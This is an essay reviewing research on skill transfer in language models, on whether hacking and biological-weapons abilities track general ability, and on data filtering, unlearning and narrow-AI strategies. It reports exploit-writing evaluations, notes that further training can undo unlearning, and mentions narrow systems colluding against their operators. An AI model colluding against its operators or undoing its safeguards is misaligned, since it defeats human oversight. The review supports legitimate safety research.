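Training on a second subject can damage what a model learned from the first. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test. After further training on mathematics, it scored 25.4%, which is about what guessing would give on a test with four options. When mathematics came first, the science score was 40.8%. Logic and science interfered with each other in both orders. Science training lowered the logic score by 5.1 points when it came after logic training and by 7.6 points when it came before.

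A model can lose abilities in this way even if they are compatible. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science and logic together, it scored 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic, both higher than when it trained on that subject alone. Its mathematics score was slightly lower, at 80.4% compared with 82.8%. A specialist model may therefore lose other abilities because its training no longer includes them. If so, a little mixed training could prevent the loss, and accidental forgetting would be an unreliable way to keep a model narrow.

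### Habits of work

The mathematics and logic problems in these experiments each need a single answer. Agent tasks take many steps, so they leave more room for general planning ability, which forum writers expect demanding tasks to require.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model improved by 5.8 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents solve problems in real software projects. After training, it reread less, made shorter code changes, and ran formal tests nearly twice as often.

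Ritchie and colleagues suggest that training on office work strengthened four habits: choosing a sensible next goal, keeping track of relevant information, remembering the original requirements, and checking the result. This is a concrete version of the argument that different demanding tasks use the same components. But they describe the causal link to long tasks as a hypothesis. Testing it would require training another copy of the model on short office tasks with the same amount of computation. If that copy improved as much at software, the length and structure of the original tasks would not explain the improvement.

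In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores on six other programming benchmarks rose by between 4.7 and 20.0 points. The largest gain came from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one. All the tasks involved programming, so this is transfer between closely related tasks. The researchers also found that, on one benchmark, the original model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case it built nearly everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place.

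All-or-nothing scoring turns small improvements in thoroughness into large gains on tasks like these, for the same reason that a model's accuracy on ten chained calls rises steeply as each call becomes more reliable. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned "a way of finishing work". That is plausible, but both studies come from Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they are useful.

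Another experiment fits this account. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model practised mathematics with a teacher that commented on its attempts. Its first attempts at programming problems were about as good as before, but it became better at using feedback to correct them. A benchmark that allows only one attempt would not have shown this improvement.

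### Taking one component away

Researchers can also look for transfer by leaving one part out of a model's training. In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for long-text reasoning. They hid labelled questions among unrelated documents and built exercises for five skills: finding a question, ignoring decoys, combining pieces from several documents, logic and calculation. Reinforcement learning on about 4,000 exercises raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on six long-text benchmarks from 46.3% to 54.0%. The researchers then repeated the training, leaving out one kind of exercise each time.

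A typical logic exercise asks for the answer to a hidden question in the document that contains two particular labels. A typical calculation exercise asks for the sum of the answers to the questions under one label, across every document where that label occurs. Removing the logic exercises lowered the calculation score by 12.3 points, while removing the calculation exercises lowered the logic score by only 6.0. The two kinds made up equal shares of the training material, so the difference doesn't come from removing more of one than the other.

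The gap is wider when we measure each loss as a share of the gain from full training. Full training raised calculation from 42.1% to 80.7% and logic from 17.5% to 68.8%. Leaving out logic therefore removed about a third of the gain in calculation, while leaving out calculation removed about an eighth of the gain in logic.

Reduction predicts this kind of asymmetry. A calculation exercise reduces to finding the right documents and answers, which the logic exercises train, and then doing some easy addition. A model that is worse at logic should therefore be worse at calculation. The logic exercises require no addition, so removing the calculation practice should harm logic performance less. A correlation can't reveal this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

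Correlations were a poor guide to the importance of logic. Across 11 existing models, logic correlated least of the five skills with performance on real long texts, at 0.77, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for the others. Yet removing the logic exercises caused substantial losses on two of the six benchmarks.

The asymmetry is only suggestive. Xiao and colleagues give no margins of error, and they don't say whether they replaced the missing exercises with others, so some of each loss could come from less training overall. Removing the exercises on combining several documents also hurt every other skill, including ignoring decoys, which fell by 10.6 points though it has no obvious need to combine documents. Removing logic may have had a similar general effect. To show that calculation depends on logic in particular, Xiao and colleagues would need to find that removing logic hurts calculation more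 than it hurts skills that don't use logic.

The experiment also gives evidence of transfer in the ordinary sense. Without any logic exercises, the model scored about 40% on logic, 29 points lower than with them but still 22 points above where it started. Practice at the other skills must have produced that 22-point gain.

### How much does the model still need to be told?

If training on knights and knaves brings out mathematics that a model already has, it would help to know how nearly present an ability is before any further training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. Imagine writing a computer program that has free use of a pretrained model and has to reach a set score on a task. The task's complexity, given that model, is the length of the shortest program that succeeds:

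C(T at score δ, given model θ) = the smallest length of P such that P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T

The program has to contain everything the model lacks. It might hold a prompt with a few worked examples, some training data and instructions for training on it, or a set of changes to the parameters. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used the model itself to compress prompts and training data. Text that the model predicts well takes up very few bits, so a program's length comes mainly from what the model could not predict.

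They tried this with three models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Text that short could not contain arithmetic, English and a method for solving word problems, so the model must have had nearly all of this already.

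Reaching the best possible score can take far more bits. SmolLM3, the smallest model, needed about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its highest score in mathematics. After its developers' post-training, about 10,000 bits were enough to get close to the best score. Post-training had made an ability that was already within reach much easier to use, although it included practice material for the same benchmark, which may explain part of the change.

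All these figures are upper bounds. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so researchers can only report the shortest one they have found. A small estimate therefore proves that an ability is nearly present, but a large one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter program yet. The measure also ignores the effort of finding the program, so a paragraph that unlocks an ability counts as short even if it took a year to find.

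This may explain why training on other tasks so readily improves mathematics. If a model lacks only a few hundred characters' worth of information, training on almost any reasoning task might supply it. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure the models that Yang and colleagues trained, so the link between the two results is an inference.

### Knowledge and reasoning

An ability that depends on particular facts should be harder to improve by practising something else. ADeLe, a method for describing what tests demand and what models can do, offers some evidence. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or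 more. A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it gets about half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more than that on any other scale. The scales were chosen in advance, so a model's levels don't depend on which other models are in the sample.

Among 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models that write out their reasoning step by step were clearly better at mathematical and logical reasoning and at picking out relevant information. They also did better at inferring what people think, though only about 300 questions tested this. Small models kept these gains after distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. Even a model with 7 billion parameters did so, but the small distilled models remained weak in knowledge. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the later version published in *Nature*, reports the same division.

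This difference doesn't show in the overall scores. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters answered 69.8% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, answered 68.3%. The totals are close because the distilled model's stronger reasoning offsets its weaker knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues compared existing models that differ in many ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of distillation or of step-by-step reasoning. But the pattern is consistent with the training experiments. Methods of working transfer from one subject to another and from large models to small ones, and facts transfer much less.

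### Does pretraining have to come first?

The strongest cases of transfer all start from a model already pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both suggest that this is why training on other subjects improves results in mathematics and science but not on logic puzzles, since pretraining text contains plenty of mathematics and few such puzzles. Neither team measured how much of each subject the pretraining text contained. Another possibility is that careful written reasoning of any kind helps on mathematics tests, while each sort of puzzle needs its own procedure.

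Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. The best program they found for Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of the school mathematics problems when they started from random parameters, and 67.6% when they started from the pretrained model. This shows that practice on a task helps little without pretraining, at least in the amounts they tried. It doesn't show how that practice would affect performance on a different task.

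Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained a small model on formal logic before training it on ordinary text. Their result suggests that narrow training can also help when it comes first, though the benefit appeared only during the later training on text.

On this evidence, training a broadly pretrained model on one demanding task often makes it better at others, provided it already has most of the knowledge they require. The gains between very different tasks seem to be modest, such as the 5.8 points in software engineering from training on office work, and much of what looks like a larger gain may come from better formatting. Training on one task does much less to teach unfamiliar procedures, and there is little sign that it supplies missing facts.

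A more decisive experiment would pretrain two models on the same text, but remove all chemistry from one model's copy. It would then train both on mathematics with reinforcement learning, testing them on chemistry before and after. If only the model pretrained on chemistry improved, transfer would mostly be drawing out what the model had learned in pretraining. If both improved by the same amount, the mathematics training would be building abilities that chemistry also uses.

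## Do dangerous abilities come with general ability, and can they be left out?

A strong model can learn general methods from many kinds of training, so abilities that depend on those methods should be hard to leave out, while abilities that depend on obscure facts should be easier. Hacking and biological weapons work both require methods and facts, but hacking seems to depend more on methods.

### Hazard tests and general strength

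Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) asked whether benchmarks meant to measure safety really measure general ability. They calculated the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including exams, mathematics and common-sense questions. This component explained 70.8% of the variance. They then used rank correlation to compare the models' positions on it with their scores on each safety benchmark. Where the correlation was high, a company could raise its safety score just by building a stronger model, and could present this as progress on safety.

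| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with the general component |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answering difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

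For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Scores that depended on knowledge rose with general strength, but scores that depended on a model's tendencies often didn't, and stronger models were more sycophantic. Dangerous abilities consist of knowledge and skill, so we would expect them to follow the pattern in the first three rows. GPQA is the closest of these to a hazard test, because anyone designing a biological or chemical weapon would have to answer hard questions in biology or chemistry.

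Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, which makes the signs of the correlations easy to misread when a test measures a hazard. On a test of weapons knowledge, the model with the fewest correct answers would get the top score. If weapons knowledge rose closely with general ability, the correlation between the safety score and general ability would therefore be near −1.

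Their models are now more than two years old, and newer results on hacking are more mixed. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights (the files containing its parameters) are open, so anyone can download and change them. The institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how well it can develop an attack that exploits it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Yet in Moonshot's own tests of general performance, K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*).

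So a model can score close to the best models on popular benchmarks and still be far behind them at hacking. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 also lagged in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may have overstated its general strength. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap in hacking. Training on a stronger model's answers might reproduce that model's performance on common tasks better than on difficult ones.

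Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, which has risen along a straight line since early 2025, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. These leads are measured against the hacking trend, so they don't show whether either model was unusually good at hacking for its general ability. Mythos Preview was also strong at other tasks, so its lead could reflect general ability rather than a particular strength in hacking.

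Older tests can no longer separate the leading models. *Section 3*, an online copy of the hacking chapter in Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview, reports that the model solved all 35 challenges it attempted from the Cybench benchmark. If several models get full marks, their scores can't correlate with anything.

A low general score would not be reassuring even if general and dangerous abilities were perfectly correlated among general-purpose models. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first large-scale harms may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. For example, MegaSyn, the drug-design program that generated designs for nerve agents, would have failed every benchmark in this section.

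### Did developers train their models to hack?

Anthropic says it did not set out to make Mythos Preview good at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with the company's earlier models. When asked to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models tried to crash open-source programs, and the researchers graded each crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

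Carlini and colleagues write that these abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This is the shared-components argument applied to software. Someone repairing a flaw and someone attacking through it both have to find it, work out which inputs trigger it, and understand what the program does next.

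However, a month earlier Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model was almost useless at exploitation, and that gap needs explaining if the two tasks draw on the same skills.

One possible answer is that exploits are long chains of steps in which a single mistake can ruin the result. A general improvement in reliability could therefore look like a sudden new talent for hacking, as with the ten chained calls described earlier. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give this explanation some support in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Their main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

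*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a post on Beren Millidge's blog, offers a rival explanation. Millidge suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on inventing cyberattacks and defending against them. Hacking suits this kind of training because software can check whether an attack worked. Carlini and colleagues mention a similar advantage in their research, where a standard tool confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 reported.

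Anthropic's statement contradicts Millidge's suspicion, but "We did not explicitly train" doesn't rule out that the model learned from security material included incidentally in its training. Ordinary software engineering tasks include security bugs, and web text includes descriptions of attacks. To find out how much this material contributed, Anthropic would have to train a second model in the same way without it.

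Some evidence suggests that models can find software flaws outside benchmarks too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had given the model to partners to look for flaws, and more searching would raise the count even without a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, the public evidence for a leap is much clearer for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

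### One model, with and without hacking material

Moonshot has published the kind of comparison that is missing for Mythos Preview. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of subjects, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model's hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general text it used partway through training and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it released and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

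Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. Moonshot may not have intended this, but reinforcement learning on security tasks gives a model direct practice at something close to hacking. A developer can easily include such tasks in a broad collection of programming tasks and then regard the resulting ability as a by-product.

Moonshot tested the models on real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, describes the conditions. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model could break into most programs in the world. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

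| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new model gained 57.2 points over K3 with the hacking material and 47.7 points without it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained.

That fraction depends on how one measures the improvement. The cuts also doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, and allowing three attempts makes the two versions look more alike. If the attempts were independent, the three Kimi scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 13%, 54% and 43%, and the released model would have kept a little over 70% of the gain. Repeated attempts at the same problem probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the released model kept most of the improvement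 on either measure.

According to Antipov, Moonshot made the two versions of K3.1 Pro the same way except for the filtering, so the difference between them is good evidence that the hacking material helped. Like the experiments on transfer between subjects, the result suggests that abilities partly overlap. If one shared ability drove every score, removing the material should have made little difference. But we would expect the released model to have stayed near K3's 33.3% if hacking had needed entirely separate work.

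But the 47.7 points don't cleanly measure how much general skill contributes to hacking. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned about security, and the new model may have become better at using that knowledge. The filter may also have missed some material, and security tasks can't be sharply separated from ordinary debugging tasks. Moonshot made both cuts together, so the comparison can't show whether the text or the practice mattered more.

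We also can't tell from these scores whether the cuts weakened the model's ordinary programming ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that the model retained general coding skills. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But we would need to compare that figure with the score of the version trained on the hacking material to show that the cuts did no harm.

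Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's model by about five points, and the released model trails it by about five. The filtering kept the released model from setting a record among these open models, but that model is still much better at hacking than K3.

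### Leaving out biology from the beginning

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to create models that lacked knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained new models from random parameters, so the models had no knowledge from earlier training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

They first used a language model to compile a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage it removed a flagged document only if a second program classified its content as hazardous. The second program classified nearly half of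 the flagged documents as not hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the filtered models might have been worse at everything because they had trained on less text.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology. They had trained the unfiltered model until it correctly answered about half the questions on the public version of the test, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering kept hazardous knowledge low in the other models, about as well as the best methods developers apply after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

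Filtering also made it harder to add the missing knowledge later. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards did. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a much larger effort.

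The qualification "unrelated abilities" also matters. A model can lose much of its knowledge of virology without getting worse at history or arithmetic, but a drug company would want to know how well it does on treating infections. The list of suspicious terms included words as ordinary as "pathogen", and the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their result shows that developers can separate hazardous biology from most other subjects. It is weaker evidence that they can separate it from closely related useful biology, as a narrow model for drug design would require.

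### Facts and skills

A rare fact is easier to filter out than a general skill because fewer documents teach it. Suppose 1,000 training documents mention a fact about a virus. A filter that removes 99% of them leaves ten. Now suppose a model learns to trace faults in software from a million documents, of which 10,000 discuss cyberattacks. If the filter removes 99% of those 10,000, the model can still learn the skill from about 99% of the original million.

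Nayebi's theorem implies that practice at other tasks need not supply the missing fact either. A model won't learn which mutation appeared in a particular experiment by repairing websites. But a stronger model may be able to infer some missing facts from general biology, so a filter that works on a small model may work less well on a large one.

Withholding facts from a model does not remove its ability to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had supplied it. Filtering therefore protects people best when the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere.

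Most real hazards involve both facts and skills. Working out why a biology experiment failed is largely a skill, and attacking a particular program requires facts about how it works. Biology and hacking therefore differ only in how much they depend on each. The two filtering experiments are not a fair test of this difference, because they also differ in several other ways.

| | Moonshot | O'Brien and colleagues |
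|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hacking | Biological weapons |
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 6.9 billion |
| Starting point | A model that already had broad training | Random parameters |
| Test | Write a working exploit | Choose an answer from four |
| Information in the test | Source code and a hint | Only the question and the options |

Any of these differences might explain why filtering seemed to work better on biology, but the last is especially important. Moonshot's test gave the model most of the facts it needed, so it mainly measured skill, whereas the biology test mainly measured knowledge. Filtering might have lowered Kimi's score further on a test that asked about known attacks without supplying any code, and it might have mattered less in biology if the researchers had given their models a textbook and asked them to plan an experiment. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Zhou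 and colleagues' finding that small models can inherit reasoning from larger ones while remaining weak in knowledge, but neither the Moonshot nor the biology experiment tested it directly.

### Removing an ability after training

A developer who discovers a hazard in a finished model may not want to train a new one, and can instead try to remove particular knowledge or abilities from the existing model. This is called unlearning. In one common approach, the developer trains the model further on both harmless and hazardous text. The training preserves the model's usual internal activity on the harmless text but disrupts it on the hazardous text, so that the model can't use the hazardous knowledge.

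In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the best post-training unlearning methods lowered scores on hazardous biology about as well as filtering did. But the effects of unlearning tend not to last. After reviewing earlier studies, they conclude that a modest amount of further training can consistently undo existing methods.

Samyak Jain and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. They found that training a finished model on a new task rarely alters its underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper", which makes an ability seem lost when the model still has it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity gives another way to describe the difference between unlearned and filtered models. After unlearning of this kind, a short program may be enough to restore the ability the model appears to have lost. A filtered model needs a longer program, because the program has to contain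 the missing facts.

An evaluator can't tell from a low score on a hazard test alone whether a model lacks an ability or merely fails to display it. They would also need to know how the developer lowered the score and how much additional training it would take to raise it again.

Filtering and unlearning have different weaknesses, so using both can help. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering alone could not stop a model from using hazardous information in a prompt, but disrupting the model's internal activity made it less able to do so. None of the defences they tried, including the combinations, withstood every kind of attack.

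Whether unlearning lasts matters most for models with open weights. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse to let customers train it further. Moonshot can't stop people from training the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro they download, or update the safeguards in those copies if somebody finds a way round them.

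## Which ways of keeping AI narrow fit the evidence?

People have proposed at least five ways to keep AI narrow. Each depends on a different claim about how abilities go together, so a finding can undermine one without affecting another. For example, selling a general model without its hacking ability works only if hacking can be separated from ordinary programming. A company that builds a separate system for every job doesn't depend on that, because it doesn't need to remove anything from a general model.

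### Systems built for one domain

The simplest approach is to train a system on only one subject. Google DeepMind began developing AlphaFold in 2018 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and trained it on sequences and on structures already determined in laboratories. In 2020 the second version dominated CASP, a blind test in which the organisers compare predictions with unreleased structures. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold has made more than 200 million predictions and that two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

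DeepMind's hurricane model is a more recent success. Google DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, and its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026). In 2025 it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts at nearly every forecast period, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). By early September 2026 it was beating them by up to 30% at five days, according to Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). However, it only matched the official forecasts on storm intensity, and its predicted tracks shifted more from one run to the next.

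Supporters of such systems want the scientific benefit without a machine that can plan, persuade or write software. AlphaFold and the hurricane model show that this is possible for some demanding tasks, because both reached the top of their fields without broad ability. But neither has to carry out a long plan or outwit an opponent, so their success doesn't refute the forum argument about running a company.

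Weather models also show that an AI can be good at one task and bad at another within the same subject. In 2025 an AI model from the European forecasting centre showed great promise at predicting where storms would go, as did DeepMind's. But the European model did worse at predicting how strong storms would become than a simple forecast based on past averages. DeepMind trained its model on global weather and individual storms together, and it predicts both path and strength well.

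### When general models overtake specialists

A specialist model's lead over general models may not last. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's models on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving its general model o1 extra programming practice, and also wrote a strategy for it by hand. Under this strategy, o1-ioi produced thousands of programs for each problem, and other software grouped them by what they did and chose which to submit. The later general model, o3, had no such help.

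| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra practice only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the hand-built strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 added 541 points, while moving to o3 added 1,051. o3 also scored higher than the specialised model, o1-ioi, on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored about 396 and o1-ioi scored 213. A gold medal required about 360. On hard problems, o3 had learned to check its fast program by writing a slower, simpler one and comparing their answers, which replaced part of the hand-built strategy.

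The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training, because OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1, and the version of o3 that attempted the Olympiad problems had newer training data. o1-ioi was also never narrow in ability, since it began as a general model. The comparison shows that a better general model can quickly make an older specialised one obsolete, but not that specialising is useless. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used their own hand-built strategy to bring a freely downloadable general model up to gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds training on contest problems to a strategy of repeated correction.

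General models now compete with specialised ones at protein design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could design proteins using only reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the results with those of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs from the general models (10.9%) bound to their targets, against 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. This comparison is rough because the two studies used partly different targets. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for the general models' designs and selected which ones to test. On a computer benchmark, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

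The general models did worst at AlphaFold's own job, predicting a whole protein structure from its sequence. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists this task among their weaknesses and adds that memory of published answers may have raised some of the benchmark scores. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* bases its conclusion on tests of one of Anthropic's models, with controls for memorisation. Ouyang also cites a benchmark on which general models beat the best automated methods from the early CASP contests, but those methods are far older than AlphaFold. Specialist models are still improving. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) released a structure predictor that it describes as state of the art, built on a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

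### What separates the two kinds of domain

Competitive programming suits general models because the problems and answers are text, software can check the answers, and the best tactics are ordinary good habits such as testing one's own work. A hurricane model takes in numbers describing the whole atmosphere, and most of what it has to learn is in that data, not in writing about the weather. This resembles the division between reasoning and knowledge in earlier experiments, where methods of working transferred easily but facts did not.

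Protein work involves both, so it is a good test of this explanation. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 proteins that hardly anybody has written about, and asked for the next amino acid. Tu repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled, to measure how much each model's accuracy depended on their order. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a gap of 45 points. The gap was 32.5 points for the best open specialist model that reads proteins from left to right, and almost zero for models from OpenAI and Google.

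Claude did better on protein families with more known members, as specialised protein models do, even though scientists had published little or nothing about those families. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained Claude on a large number of protein sequences. If so, Claude overtook the specialised models at this task by learning from the same kind of data, and general reasoning alone would not have been enough.

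In a domain that depends on specialised data, specialist models have an advantage only until a developer adds that data to a general model. Anthropic apparently did this with protein data, and another company could presumably do it with weather data. A safety strategy based on narrow AI can still work after general models overtake specialists, because a specialist only has to be good enough for people to choose it over a general model. But that choice becomes harder to defend as the general model's lead grows.

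Narrow AI is also limited because developers need a task with a clear measure of success. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind chose protein structure because it was a problem "where they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". Governing a city or running a company has no such measure. A narrow system can still be dangerous in its own domain, as MegaSyn was.

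### Narrow systems distilled from general ones

A developer could also derive a narrow system from a general one. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, works out a version of this for a time when AI can already build better AI. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something. In Drexler's scheme, a general system rewrites itself to be as small as possible while still being able to learn whatever people teach it.

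The smallest good learner should contain almost no knowledge. It would leave out vocabulary, history, most of biology, and any detailed plan for acting on the outside world, because these take up space and it can learn them later. Developers would then teach each copy only what one job requires, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft. They could restart each copy from a saved state after every task to stop knowledge from building up, and compress it again to remove its ability to learn.

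Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that a developer could make a narrow agent by training it on limited data or distilling it from a general model, and then restrict its actions to one job, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. They think such agents might be safe if their limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough, but they warn that several narrow systems could work together against their operators.

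Drexler's version depends on separating the ability to learn from knowledge of the world, and today's language models give little reason to think this is possible. They learn new tasks quickly because they have already been trained on an enormous amount of text. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, training on school mathematics achieved almost nothing without pretraining. Some other design might learn quickly while knowing almost nothing, but these experiments provide no evidence of one.

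Ordinary distillation has done better. Zhou and colleagues' small distilled models kept much of their teachers' reasoning but remained weak in knowledge, which is part of what Drexler wants. The models were still general, though. To make a narrow one, a developer would have to choose the teacher's answers from one field and then check what else the student had picked up.

Limiting how much knowledge a specialist receives would not be enough either. The genome of a virus might be 30,000 letters long. Each letter has four possible values, so the genome holds at most 60,000 bits, far less than a textbook of a million characters holds even after good compression. Any useful course of study is therefore large enough to contain dangerous facts, and somebody has to check its content. Drexler adds that the learner may infer things its teachers left out, and that it can be extremely hard to judge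 how much.

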